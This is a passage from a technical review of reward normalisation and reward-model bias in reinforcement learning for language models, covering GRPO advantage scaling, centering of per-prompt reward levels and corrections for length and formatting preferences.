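| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 0.88 | −0.13 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 0.13 | −0.88 |

The effect has an exact form for large groups. Let p be the model's success rate on a prompt. Subtracting only the mean makes training follow the gradient of p, which maximises the average success rate. Also dividing by the standard deviation, √(p(1 − p)), makes training follow the gradient of 2 · arcsin(√p). Raising the success rate from 10 to 11 percent, or from 89 to 90 percent, then counts about 1.6 times as much as raising it from 50 to 51 percent. A developer might want extra weight on hard problems but has less reason to want it on problems the model has nearly mastered.

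### Rescaling whole tasks

Dr. GRPO's solution works less well when tasks use different metrics. Lv and colleagues train on nine kinds of long-document task. They score some answers as right or wrong and others by measures such as overlap with a reference summary. Without any division by a standard deviation, tasks whose rewards vary widely produce larger updates.

Lv and colleagues therefore divide by one number per task, the root mean square of its prompts' standard deviations. If a task has one prompt where the model gets one answer in eight right and another where it gets four in eight right, that number is √((0.109 + 0.25) / 2) = 0.424, and correct answers get advantages of 2.06 on the first prompt and 1.18 on the second. The ratio between them is 1.75, the same as under Dr. GRPO, so the method preserves differences in difficulty within the task. Across the nine tasks, the average size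 of the advantages varied by 54 percent of its mean under Dr. GRPO, 34 percent under GRPO and 18 percent under this method.

A second step explicitly gives difficulty extra weight. It multiplies positive advantages by exp(0.5 − p̂), where p̂ is the estimated share of successful answers, and divides negative ones by the same factor. With one success in eight, the factor is 1.45.

GRPO alone raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average on six long-document benchmarks from 53.0 to 62.2, and adding task-level rescaling and difficulty weights raised it to 63.0. The score on CorpusQA, which requires combining many documents, rose from 65.1 to 69.6, but that on MRCR, a retrieval test, fell from 67.5 to 65.5. Lv and colleagues did not test the rescaling without the difficulty weights. Two other settings for estimating difficulty gave averages of 61.3 and 61.5, below plain GRPO, so the evidence for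 task-level rescaling is weak.

### Equal rewards at the median

Su, Choudhuri and colleagues (2025), in *MedGRPO*, report a much larger effect. They train a model to interpret medical videos from several datasets. On the task of locating instruments, the median score is about 0.5 in one dataset and 0.12 in another. They convert each raw score m to

1 / (1 + exp(−3 · (m − median) / IQR)),

where the median and the interquartile range (IQR) come from the model's scores on that dataset and task before reinforcement learning. A median answer earns 0.5 everywhere.

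Without this conversion, training collapsed. The score for locating instruments fell from 0.177 to 0.010, and accuracy in judging whether surgeons had a safe view fell from 89 to 2 percent. With the conversion, the two scores were 0.202 and 90 percent. Su and colleagues explain that larger rewards on easy datasets had dominated the updates.

That explanation is doubtful because they use GRPO, which subtracts the mean reward for each prompt and divides by the standard deviation. All answers to a prompt belong to the same dataset, so this already cancels any constant shift or rescaling of that dataset's rewards. Yu and colleagues, who divide rewards by the length of the reference answer, similarly note that this has no effect under GRPO but may be crucial in algorithms that don't normalise rewards within each prompt.

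Either the curve's shape or its effect on how parts of the reward combine must matter. For location tasks, Su and colleagues multiply the converted score by 0.4 if the answer is unreadable. With raw scores, an answer with no overlap would earn 0 whether it was readable or not, so the penalty would have no effect on it. The curve never reaches 0, so when the median and IQR are both 0.12, an answer with no overlap earns 0.047 if readable and 0.019 if not, and GRPO enlarges that small difference. This might explain why, without the conversion, location scores collapsed but scores for describing a region of the video did not (3.47 without it and 3.44 with it). The experiment shows that the conversion helped, but not that equal medians were the reason.

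### Ranks instead of scores

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Distributional Reward Calibration and Budget-Neutral Credit Assignment for Multimodal RLVR*, go further and discard the sizes of rewards altogether. They rank the N answers to a prompt and give each the advantage

Φ⁻¹((rank − 0.5) / N),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into the matching point on a standard bell curve. Tied answers share the average of their values. In a group of eight, no advantage can exceed 1.53, compared with 2.65 under GRPO.

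Chen and colleagues prove that this method gives every task the same distribution of advantages if rewards are continuous. The result doesn't hold for right-or-wrong rewards, because they produce many ties. If one answer in eight is correct, it gets an advantage of 1.53, but if four are correct, each gets 0.77. With graded rewards, the method erases differences that GRPO keeps, giving scores of 1, 2 and 10 the same advantages as scores of 1, 9 and 10.

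The full method also redistributes each answer's advantage among its words. The table gives percentage accuracy on five tests of reasoning about images. Chen and colleagues took the first two rows from an earlier paper.

| | MMMU | MathVista | MathVision | ZeroBench | WeMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 62.4 | 73.8 | 47.4 | 19.8 | 54.1 |
| GRPO | 65.1 | 76.2 | 48.8 | 22.6 | 56.6 |
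| Ranks only | 65.3 | 77.6 | 52.8 | not tested | not tested |
| Full method | 68.7 | 80.6 | 56.6 | 18.9 | 45.6 |

Using ranks alone beat GRPO by 0.2 to 3.9 points on three tests, but Chen and colleagues tried this only on the tests where the full method did well. On the other two, the model scored worse after training with the full method than before, and nobody knows which step caused this.

### Converting units or erasing differences

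When two rewards measure different things on unrelated scales, rescaling them converts their units. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a model to use software tools, giving it a format reward of 0 or 1 and a correctness reward from −3 to 3. When they added the two rewards and dropped GRPO's division, the model learned correctness but not format, perhaps because the correctness reward has six times the range.

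Keeping the division, however, can hide how much better one answer is than another. Suppose an answer can earn 1 point for each of two requirements. In a group of two answers, totals of 0 and 1 produce the same advantages as totals of 0 and 2, about −0.71 and 0.71, although the better answer meets one requirement in the first case and both in the second. Liu and colleagues normalise each reward separately and then add the results, which gives the better answer 0.71 in the first case and 1.41 in the second. On the tool task, this improved both format and correctness compared with GRPO.

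Rewards that already share a unit don't need conversion. In *GoLongRL*, exact-match and multiple-choice questions make up 64 percent of the data, and both earn 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model solved every prompt of one kind half the time and every prompt of the other kind 95 percent of the time, the standard deviations would be 0.5 and 0.22. Dividing rewards by these would multiply the easier kind's weight by 2.3 relative to the harder kind's, even though the model has little left to learn from the easier kind.

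Normalising can also remove weights that mark some prompts as more important. If a developer multiplies rewards by 10 on prompts where a mistake could injure someone, GRPO divides the 10 out, and so does task-level rescaling. The developer has to apply such weights after normalising or include more examples of the important task. Liu and colleagues found that weights often fail when one goal is much easier than another, because the model optimises the easy goal anyway. They fix this by giving the easier reward only when an answer also reaches a set score on the harder goal.

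A Bradley–Terry lead of 2 always stands for 88 percent agreement, but it may not stand for the same difference in quality in every category. In Sun and colleagues' model of annotators, agreement depends on the product of the annotators' skill and the difference in quality, and comparisons reveal only that product. If annotators are half as good at judging poems as programs, the same difference in quality produces a margin half as large. Doubling the poetry margins would correct for this, but it would exaggerate the differences if the margins are smaller because the poems really are closer in quality. The labels could be identical in both cases. To find out which is true, a developer could test the annotators on poems with deliberately added faults and on programs with faults of similar seriousness.

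## Whether prompts with higher scores have better answers

Preference data does not determine the overall level of a prompt's scores, yet trained reward models score the answers to some prompts much higher than the answers to others. If those levels are accidents of training, a developer should be able to subtract them without harming pooled selection, where the model selects answers from many prompts at once. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this with Poolwise, a protocol that evaluates reward models by the quality of the answers they select this way.

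### How Poolwise works

Poolwise reports the mean quality of the answers that pooled selection keeps and how often the reward model correctly ranks two answers to the same prompt.

The main pool comes from HelpSteer, a dataset in which one annotator rated each answer's helpfulness from 0 to 4. The pool has 378 prompts with four answers each, and Modrzejewski and Radzikowski kept 30 percent, or 454 answers. They scored the pool with six public reward models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Three were trained on preferences between pairs of answers, and three on ratings of single answers.

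To remove the levels, they had two small language models write twelve more answers to each prompt, then subtracted the average score of those reference answers from the score of each answer in the pool. This leaves rankings within a prompt unchanged.

Poolwise also divides a reward model's shortfall from perfect selection into two parts. Suppose a developer keeps two answers out of four. The reward model scores the answers to prompt A at 5 and 4 and the answers to prompt B at 3 and 2, while annotators rate A's answers 4 and 1 and B's answers 2 and 3. The two highest-scored answers both belong to A, and their mean rating is 2.5. Taking the top-scored answer to each prompt would raise the mean to 3, the best result possible without changing the reward model's ranking within a prompt. Taking the two best-rated answers would raise it to 3.5. The gap between 2.5 and 3 is allocation headroom, which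 comes from taking too many answers from one prompt and too few from another. The gap between 3 and 3.5 is ordering headroom, which comes from ranking answers to the same prompt wrongly.

On HelpSteer, the six reward models had allocation headroom of 0.36 to 0.48 points but ordering headroom of 0.04 to 0.06. Nearly all of the shortfall therefore came from how the scores compared across prompts. Both kinds of headroom are somewhat overstated, because the same noisy ratings are used to make the perfect selection and to measure its quality.

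### What centering costs

Centering lowered the mean helpfulness of the selected answers for all six reward models. The first three in the table learned from preferences and the last three from ratings.

| Reward model | Share of selection replaced | Mean rating of answers that left | Mean rating of answers that entered | Change in mean helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Qwen3) | 50% | 3.31 | 2.65 | −0.33 |
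| Skywork-Reward (Llama 3.1) | 50% | 3.24 | 2.71 | −0.26 |
| Tulu 3 | 38% | 3.15 | 2.76 | −0.15 |
| ArmoRM | 28% | 3.30 | 2.84 | −0.13 |
| URM | 31% | 3.27 | 2.79 | −0.15 |
| DPA | 23% | 3.21 | 2.92 | −0.07 |

The exchange formula explains each row. For the first model, centering replaced half the selection with answers rated 0.66 points lower on average, which changed the selection's average rating by 0.50 × (−0.66) = −0.33. The average rating in the whole pool was 2.83, and for four of the six models, the answers that centering brought in averaged less than that.

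The losses are large compared with the reward models' original advantage over random selection. Selecting by raw score gave answers with a mean rating of 3.20 to 3.33, which is 0.4 to 0.5 above random selection. Centering removed about three quarters of that advantage for the first Skywork model and about a seventh for DPA. After centering, 29 to 102 fewer of the 454 selected answers came from the third of prompts with the best-rated answers, and 28 to 91 more came from the third with the worst-rated answers.

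The loss appeared whether Modrzejewski and Radzikowski kept 10 percent of the pool or 70 percent. They also tried subtracting only part of each level, which would help if the levels were partly signal and partly bias in the same proportion everywhere. For five of the six models, the best amount to subtract was zero. For Tulu 3, it was zero on one half of the prompts and a tenth of the level on the other half.

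In another test, they fitted predictors of helpfulness on half of the prompts and tried them on the rest. A predictor that used only the prompt's part of the score selected answers with a mean rating of 3.02 to 3.15, although it could not distinguish between answers to the same prompt. Predictors that used only the centered scores, which capture differences between answers to the same prompt, reached 2.94 to 3.23. For both Skywork models, the predictor that used the prompt's part selected higher-rated answers than the one that used the centered scores.

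Two other pools gave similar results with different measures of quality. In RoSE, annotators check summaries of news articles for key facts from a reference summary. Centering lowered the share of these facts that appeared in the selected summaries for five of six models, by up to 5.2 percentage points, though the drop was clearly larger than chance would explain for only four. For the sixth model, ArmoRM, the share rose by 0.3 points, which is within the margin of error.

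On IFEval, a program checks whether answers follow instructions such as a word limit, so lenient or harsh annotators can't affect the result. Centering lowered the pass rate by 6 to 11 percentage points for all six models. On 272 of the 541 prompts, the six answers either all passed or all failed. Only the level can help a developer choose between those prompts, and centering removes it.

### Training on correct, shuffled and missing averages

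Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also tested whether teaching a reward model the right levels improves its selections. A reward model that learns from ratings minimises the squared difference between each score and its rating. Write eᵢ for the score of answer i minus its rating, and ē for the average error over the answers to one prompt. The loss for that prompt then splits into two parts:

average of eᵢ² = average of (eᵢ − ē)² + ē².

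The first part depends only on how scores differ within the prompt, and the second compares the prompt's average score with its average rating. If annotators rate two answers 4 and 2 and the reward model scores them 3 and 1, the first part is 0 and the second is 1.

Each reward model had three versions. One was trained with the correct average ratings, one with the averages shuffled between prompts, and one without the second part of the loss. All three started from the same network and used the data in the same order. The training set had 5,239 HelpSteer prompts, and the test set had 1,123 others. The results are averages over five training runs.

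| Size of model | Average ratings in training | Mean helpfulness of selected answers | Accuracy within prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | Correct | 3.345 | 75.3% |
| 1.7 billion parameters | Shuffled | 3.234 | 74.7% |
| 1.7 billion parameters | Omitted | 3.226 | 76.1% |
| 0.6 billion parameters | Correct | 3.297 | 73.4% |
| 0.6 billion parameters | Shuffled | 3.175 | 73.7% |
| 0.6 billion parameters | Omitted | 3.202 | 74.2% |

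The correct averages gave the best selection in every run. But the version without averages ranked answers within a prompt slightly better, so a developer who chose between reward models by their accuracy on pairs would have picked one that selects worse data.

A second set of reward models was trained on HelpSteer2, a later dataset with two answers to each prompt. At the larger size, the model trained on correct averages scored 0.08 points higher than the one trained on shuffled averages and 0.18 higher than a Bradley–Terry model. When the models chose the best of four answers to one prompt, the correct-average model led the Bradley–Terry model by only 0.02, which is within the margin of error. This matches the theory, since Bradley–Terry training receives no direct information about reward levels. The average of two ratings also gives the network information about how good those two answers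 are in absolute terms, so the benefit of correct averages does not prove that some prompts have consistently better answers.

Absolute labels can also come from ordinary use. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to judge users' satisfaction with an answer from their follow-up messages. This produced 186,000 answers labelled on a four-step scale from rejection to explicit satisfaction. Its reward model estimates the probabilities that satisfaction lies above the first, second and third steps, and the score is 1 plus their sum. For example, probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 give a score of 2.6. Like ratings of single answers, these labels constrain the level of the scores.

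On 948 held-out answers from many conversations, the new model was better than several Bradley–Terry models at scoring answers that satisfied users above those that did not. The comparison favours it somewhat, because the test labels came from nearly the same procedure as its training labels. On HelpSteer, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that the new model's selections had a mean rating of 3.24, within the range of the six other reward models, and that centering lowered that mean by 0.17 points.

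Labels on a common scale can also introduce bias against a whole category. Users often complain when a chatbot correctly refuses a harmful request, so Peng and colleagues corrected about 572 labels. Without that correction, the smaller version's accuracy on pairs where a refusal was the better answer fell from 90 to 29 percent.

### Scores vary more between prompts than ratings do

If levels measured only quality, they should account for about as much of the variation in scores as in human ratings. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimated the between-prompt share for both, which is the variance between prompts divided by the total variance. If the prompts' levels have a variance of 1 and answers vary around their prompt's level with a variance of 3, the share is 0.25.

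On HelpSteer, the share was 0.26 for human ratings but 0.45 to 0.65 for the scores of eighteen models. On HelpSteer2, it was −0.01 for human ratings (no detectable variation between prompts) but 0.34 to 0.64 for the scores of the six core models. If these figures are taken at face value, the models greatly exaggerate how much quality differs between prompts.

Noise in the ratings may explain some of the excess on HelpSteer. When a single annotator rates each answer, random errors add variation within prompts and lower the human share. Correcting for this raises the share to between 0.32 and 0.55, depending on how reliable the annotators were, and the upper end overlaps with the models' shares. The correction makes no difference on HelpSteer2, where the share is already zero. But HelpSteer2's annotators rated the answers to each prompt one after another, and the two ratings have a slight negative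 correlation (−0.08) in the training data. The annotators may have graded each answer partly against the other, which would hide real differences between prompts.

A high between-prompt share can also mean that a reward model understates differences within prompts, rather than exaggerating the levels. So the excess is not a direct measure of bias. Other tests by Modrzejewski and Radzikowski give clearer evidence of what the levels contain:

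- On HelpSteer, they compared a model's average score on half of a prompt's answers with the average human rating of the other half. The correlation was 0.22 to 0.31, not far below the 0.38 between the human ratings of the two halves. This part of the level is signal, since it predicts the quality of answers that the model did not score.
- They replaced every prompt with the same instruction, such as "Please respond." The scores still clustered by original prompt, presumably because answers to one prompt resemble each other. But the correlation between average scores and average ratings fell from 0.40–0.58 to between −0.03 and 0.15. A reward model can therefore give related answers similar scores for reasons that have little to do with quality.
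- On HelpSteer2, answers to longer prompts scored lower than answers to shorter ones for all seventeen models tested, by 0.02 to 0.39 standard deviations. Human ratings showed no clear difference. For ten of the models, the drop in scores was clearly larger than the drop in ratings, which points to bias against answers to long prompts.

Centering also had a more mixed effect on HelpSteer2, as one would expect if its levels contain less signal. Subtracting the average score of a prompt's two answers raised the rank correlation between scores and ratings for four of the six core models, whereas on HelpSteer, centering on a prompt's own answers lowered it for all six. Centering still lowered the mean rating of the selected HelpSteer2 answers by 0.01 to 0.24 points, perhaps because an average of only two scores is very noisy.

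The right share of variation between prompts also depends on which answers are in the pool. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. The four answers came from closely related models, so they had little room to differ. Prompts accounted for 81 percent of the variation in the reference labels and 74 percent of the variation in GPT-5's scores. The labels are stored scores that only approximate true quality, but GPT-5 did not exaggerate the differences between prompts relative to them. On a set of mathematics problems with 32 answers each, where the labels record which answers are correct, the share was 30 percent.

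| Answers | Share in ratings or labels | Share in model scores |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | −0.01 | 0.34 to 0.64 |
| HelpSteer | 0.26 | 0.45 to 0.65 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.30 | not reported |

Giving every prompt the same level would set the share to zero on all four datasets. Only HelpSteer2's ratings are consistent with that target.

Landesberg concludes that agreement about levels makes GPT-5 look like a better judge than it is for best-of-n sampling. GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the labels overall, but only 0.27 within prompts. Together with the shares, these figures imply a correlation of about 0.53 between the prompts' average scores and their average labels. In best-of-n sampling, GPT-5's choices achieved only 21 percent of the possible improvement over random choice. But agreement about levels is useful in pooled selection,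 so a developer needs to know which kind of selection an evaluation is meant to predict.

### Predictable levels can still be wrong

A prompt's average reward is partly predictable from its text, even in Bradley–Terry models. In *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026) collected 32 answers to each prompt from each of five language models. The prompts covered coding, mathematics, instruction following and general chat. They then predicted each prompt's average reward by applying a linear formula to a numerical summary of its text. The predictions explained 22 to 59 percent of the variation on new prompts, depending on the language model and on which of three reward models scored the answers.

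They suggest that reward models may settle on one scale because they learn from many prompts with only a few answers each. Some kinds of answer, such as refusals, may also get low scores whatever the prompt, which would give different prompts a common reference point. Either could explain why centering hurt the preference-trained models in Poolwise, even though their training data did not determine the levels.

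But levels can be predictable without measuring quality. A reward model that took 3 points off every poem would have very predictable levels. Human ratings hardly differ between prompts on HelpSteer2, but Modrzejewski and Radzikowski could predict 7 to 31 percent of the variation in the prompts' average rewards from the prompts' text.

Hasanaliyev and colleagues also used their predictions for routing, which means sending each prompt to the language model most likely to answer it well. This worked better than sending every prompt to the same model. But routing compares different models' expected rewards on the same prompt, so a shift in the prompt's level cancels out. Its success shows that the predictions capture differences between language models, but not that a prompt with a higher level has better answers.

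### Fair reward models and the limits of the evidence

The Poolwise results need not contradict Ouyang and colleagues' finding that fairness-regularised reward models select better data. Ouyang and colleagues used a fairness penalty that changes margins, and they tested it with best-of-n sampling. Centering changes only levels, so it affects only pooled selection. The penalty could therefore improve rankings within prompts even if equalising levels makes pooled selection worse. Running Poolwise on their reward models would show whether the penalty also damages useful information about levels.

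The evidence on centering also concerns individual prompts rather than task categories. Subtracting one average from all coding scores and another from all poetry scores would preserve differences between prompts within each category, so it might do less harm than centering each prompt's scores. RoSE can't be used to test this, because all its answers are news summaries. RoSE and IFEval also differ from HelpSteer in subject, source of answers and measure of quality, so Modrzejewski and Radzikowski can't tell which of these differences matters.

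The size of the loss also depends on which model writes the reference answers. The loss ranged from 0.07 to 0.33 points with the original twelve references, and from 0.02 to 0.26 with six references from a third small model, Phi-3.5-mini. The original references were also two to three times as long as the HelpSteer answers, so their average score is not a pure measure of the prompt's level.

Finally, nobody has yet shown that the better selections produce a better language model. In a preliminary test, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used DPO to train one copy of a 1.7-billion-parameter model on data selected by raw scores and another on data selected by centered scores. The two training sets shared a little under half of their examples. Two AI judges found no difference between the resulting models. But each model won only 50 to 51 percent of comparisons with the original, so neither training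 set had a measurable effect. The judges were also unreliable, since reversing the order of the two answers usually changed their verdict. The test therefore can't show whether raw and centered selection are equally good for fine-tuning.

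## Whether longer answers earn their higher rewards

A reward gap between coding and poetry cancels when a developer compares answers to the same prompt, but a preference for length doesn't, because one answer may have 50 words and another 500. If a reward model scores long answers too highly, the score differences between answers to the same prompt are wrong, which affects best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning as well as pooled selection. Subtracting each prompt's average score doesn't correct the error, because it leaves those differences unchanged.

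Length is also hard to judge because it can be either a fault or a sign of quality. Suppose someone asks how to get red wine out of a shirt, and a short answer recommends cold water and salt. One longer answer adds a warning that hot water can set the stain, while another repeats the same advice three times in different words. Both longer answers may have 80 words, but only the one with the warning deserves a higher score than the short answer. A correction based on word count alone would treat both longer answers the same way.

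### Early corrections

According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), Prasann Singhal and colleagues found in *A Long Way to Go* (2023) that annotators choose longer answers disproportionately often, so a reward model can learn to use length as a proxy for quality. In the data behind *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), however, preferred answers were only slightly longer on average than rejected ones.

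A reward model can give longer texts higher scores even when the preferred texts in its training data are shorter on average. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* describes a training set in which the preferred texts averaged 623 tokens (words or parts of words) and the rejected ones 707. The scores of a Bradley–Terry model trained on this set still had a correlation of 0.53 with length on a separate test.

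Early remedies treated the whole effect of length as an error. A length penalty subtracts a fixed amount per character, often 0.001, so 1,000 extra characters lower the reward by 1 point. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) presents a more uniform distribution of rewards across lengths as an improvement, which amounts to favoring equal reward levels for short and long answers.

Yann Dubois and colleagues corrected the AI judge in AlpacaEval instead, with a regression that they published in 2024. In simplified form, it is

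log(P / (1 − P)) = a + b · d,

where P is the probability that the judge prefers a model's answer to the reference answer, d is the difference in length, and a is the model's advantage at equal length. The length-controlled win rate is the value of P when d is 0. If a is 0.2, b is 0.6 and the model's answers are longer by d = 1, the raw win rate is 69 percent and the corrected one is 55 percent. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) applies the same idea to a site where users vote between chatbots, by adding differences in length and formatting to a Bradley–Terry model of the votes.

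The regression doesn't show why longer answers win. If they win because they contain more useful information, b includes the value of that information, and setting d to 0 removes that value.

### Padding and information

In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) divide an answer's quality into two parts. Desirability covers properties such as correctness, consistency and lack of toxicity, and doesn't depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, measured by conditional entropy, and usually grows with length. They assume quality rises with the sum of the two.

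In one experiment, GPT-4 answered the AlpacaEval prompts under different instructions, and a GPT-4 judge compared the results with ordinary GPT-4 answers. Pasting the same answer three times tripled its length without adding information, and these answers won less than half of their comparisons. Answers full of broad, unrelated details also lost. The judge therefore doesn't simply reward length, though it did prefer detailed answers to ordinary ones and ordinary ones to concise ones.

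People also voted on some of the comparisons. The table gives the percentage that each kind of answer won. In the last two columns, GPT-4 wrote the reference answer to fall in the same 200-word length range as the answer being tested.

| Instruction to GPT-4 | People | Judge, raw | Judge, length-controlled | People, similar lengths | Judge, similar lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 | 29.6 | 28.4 |
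| Be detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 | 56.0 | 55.4 |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 | 58.9 | 57.8 |

The raw win rates were within about 5 points of the human votes, while the length-controlled ones were off by 7 to 24 points. The regression ranked the detailed, relevant and logical answers below the merely detailed ones, the reverse of how people ranked them. The correction was therefore much too large to predict human preference well. But people may also overrate length, so their votes don't prove that the extra words were useful.

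Hu and colleagues also scored the answers with ten reward models. All ten gave concise answers the lowest average score and detailed answers the highest, which they call length bias. But people ranked the answers in the same order, so the order alone isn't evidence of bias. A reward model would be biased if it exaggerated the differences or raised scores as much for padding as for detail.

Similar-length references also help show how much of a language model's improvement comes from writing more. DPO made the answers of three Tülu 2 models about 40 percent longer and raised the models' win rates by 4.7, 6.5 and 8.3 points. Against references of similar length, the gains were 3.2, 5.1 and 7.0 points, so most of the improvement remained when length was roughly equal.

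### Letting the prompt set the weight of length

*Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) argues that the right weight for length depends on the question. Someone who asks for a simple explanation of a difficult topic may want several paragraphs, while someone who asks what makes garlic spicy may want one sentence.

They compared three corrections on WebGPT, a collection of 19,600 human comparisons of answers to open questions. Data balancing changes the training set so that longer answers win no more often than shorter ones. ODIN gives the reward model separate outputs for length and quality, and discards the length output after training. The adaptive method keeps both outputs and combines them as

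r(x, y) = q(x, y) + w(x) · ℓ(x, y),

where q is the quality score, ℓ is the length score, and w is a weight that the network predicts from the prompt. Suppose a long answer has q = 1.0 and ℓ = 2, and a short answer has q = 1.4 and ℓ = 0. If w is 0.5, the long answer wins by 2.0 to 1.4. If w is 0.1, the short answer wins by 1.4 to 1.2.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Correlation of score with length | Failures when preferred answer is longer | Failures on other pairs |
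|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62.2% | 0.51 | 19.5% | 64.2% |
| Data balancing | 59.1% | −0.11 | 44.3% | 37.2% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | −0.07 | 45.1% | 39.1% |
| Adaptive | 63.2% | −0.02 | 30.5% | 46.6% |

Data balancing and ODIN removed the correlation between reward and length but made the reward model less accurate. The adaptive method also removed the correlation, and it slightly raised accuracy.

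Bu and colleagues call a pair "length-sensitive" if annotators preferred the longer answer and "length-neutral" otherwise. These categories depend only on which answer annotators chose, although their names suggest a difference between questions. A reward model that ranked answers purely by length would get every length-sensitive pair right and nearly every length-neutral pair wrong. Any correction that weakens the influence of length will therefore tend to raise the failure rate on length-sensitive pairs and lower it on length-neutral pairs, whatever the questions are like.

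Overall accuracy is better evidence. It fell by 3 to 4 points, which means length helped predict what annotators chose. This may be partly because longer answers were better and partly because annotators liked long answers regardless of quality. Accuracy on their labels can't separate the two.

The next test used each reward model to train a language model, and GPT-4o compared the answers with those from the standard reward model.

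| Reward model used in training | Average answer length | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 261 | – | – | – |
| Data balancing | 125 | 25% | 30% | 45% |
| ODIN | 206 | 28% | 41% | 31% |
| Adaptive | 228 | 37% | 35% | 28% |

AI judges often favour longer answers, so the poor result for data balancing may partly reflect how short its answers were. The adaptive method's answers were also shorter than the standard model's but won more often. A preference for length can't explain that, so it is reasonable evidence that the adaptive method preserved or improved quality.

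The gain in reward-model accuracy is less dependable. The adaptive method was more accurate than data balancing and ODIN in all four further tests, which used other datasets or other base models. But it beat the standard reward model in only one of them, on a subset of HH-RLHF. It was 1.7 points worse on questions from Stack Exchange, 1.2 points worse with Llama 3 8B and 0.3 points worse with Vicuna 13B.

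Another experiment supports giving length more weight for some kinds of questions than others. Bu and colleagues took forum questions about academia, cooking, baking and law, lengthened the preferred answers and shortened the rejected ones, then did the reverse. The change in accuracy between the two versions shows how much a reward model relies on length. ODIN relied little on length in any of the forums, while the adaptive method relied on it more in forums where human ratings rose more with length.

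### Human preferences as the target

Requiring zero correlation between reward and length has the same flaw as demographic parity, because even a perfectly accurate reward would violate it wherever longer answers are better. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) instead compares reward models' preferences with people's.

GPT-4o rewrote answers to 100 questions to make them longer without changing anything else. It then shortened each longer version, so that both answers in a pair had been rewritten. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Skew is the share of pairs in which a person or model prefers the longer version. It averaged 60.1 percent across four reward models and was 33.7 percent for people (30 of the 89 pairs with a clear majority).

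A human skew well below 50 percent makes sense if most of the added words were padding. A reward model with a skew of exactly 50 percent would then reward padding more than people do, even though it would look neutral.

Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced the skew by adding training pairs that ranked the preferred answer above a padded version of the rejected one. Together with similar pairs against jargon and vagueness, these lowered the average length skew to 45.2 percent. General ability declined only slightly, with accuracy on RewardBench falling by about 0.9 points.

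A judge can match people's overall skew and still disagree with them on individual pairs. Two judges could each prefer the longer answer in 34 of 100 pairs, with no pair in common. Here, the skew moved 14.9 points closer to the human figure, but disagreement with the human majority on individual pairs fell by only 3.6 points. If every changed verdict went from the longer answer to the shorter one, about 9 in 100 verdicts started to match the majority and about 6 stopped matching it. When the extra training concerned length alone, disagreement fell by 3.4 points, with a 95 percent interval from a fall of 17.8 to a rise of 11.0.

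The human verdicts were noisy too. The published agreement figure implies that all three judges agreed on only about 16 percent of the length pairs. Three coin tosses would match 25 percent of the time, though the comparison isn't exact because the judges could also declare a tie. As a group, people clearly preferred answers without padding, but their verdict on any one pair isn't a reliable standard.

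A target based on human choices also applies only to the kind of length that people judged. People chose the longer answer in 34 percent of the pairs with artificial padding, but participants in the experiment by Hu and colleagues preferred detailed answers to ordinary ones 62 percent of the time. A developer who trained toward 34 percent on both kinds of pair would teach the reward model to penalise information.

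The choice of target matters even more for formatting. Reward models preferred answers with lists or other structure about 90 percent of the time, and Bharadwaj and colleagues found that people preferred them about as often. Training the models against structure lowered their skew by 10 points. The models' disagreement with people then rose from 12.6 to 17.3 percent, though the rise is within the margin of error.

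By contrast, *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* treats a win rate of 50 percent as ideal for answers in bold or list format. Its method lowered the win rate from 89.0 to 51.2 percent for bold text and from 92.5 to 52.0 percent for lists. Accuracy rose on three of the four parts of RewardBench and fell from 98.3 to 93.0 percent on the fourth.

In that experiment, the researchers had added false labels in favour of formatting, including pairs with identical wording in which only one version was bold. Removing a preference that false labels created is a fair test of the method. But 50 percent isn't necessarily the right target for real answers, because a numbered list can make a recipe or other instructions easier to follow.

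### Evidence that quality survives

A reward model that stops relying on length will usually become less accurate on pairs in which the preferred answer is longer. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, point out that this drop need not mean the model has become worse at assessing quality. Ranking by length alone would give 100 percent accuracy on those pairs. Such pairs make up 58 percent of their HH-RLHF test set, so relying on length also inflates overall accuracy.

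Their method first trains an ordinary reward model. A small network then learns to predict the model's scores from length alone, and further training penalises any correlation between the scores and those predictions. The network can learn a curve instead of a straight line. In one reward model, scores rose steadily with length up to about 100 tokens, then levelled off and sometimes fell slightly.

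With Qwen2.5 7B as the base model, the correction lowered the reward model's accuracy from 80.7 to 73.6 percent on pairs with a longer preferred answer and raised it from 56.9 to 65.7 percent on pairs with a shorter one. Overall accuracy hardly changed, going from 70.1 to 69.8 percent. The more important evidence comes from a language model that Zhao and colleagues trained by DPO on the corrected reward model's choices. Its answers were 30 percent shorter than those of a model trained with the standard reward model, yet its raw win rate was higher, at 67.3 percent compared with 61.7. A second base model showed the same pattern, with a smaller gain. Scores on IFEval, where a program checks the answers, rose by 1.6 points for both base models. This is good evidence that the correction preserved quality, although Zhao and colleagues themselves question whether human preferences are independent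 of length.

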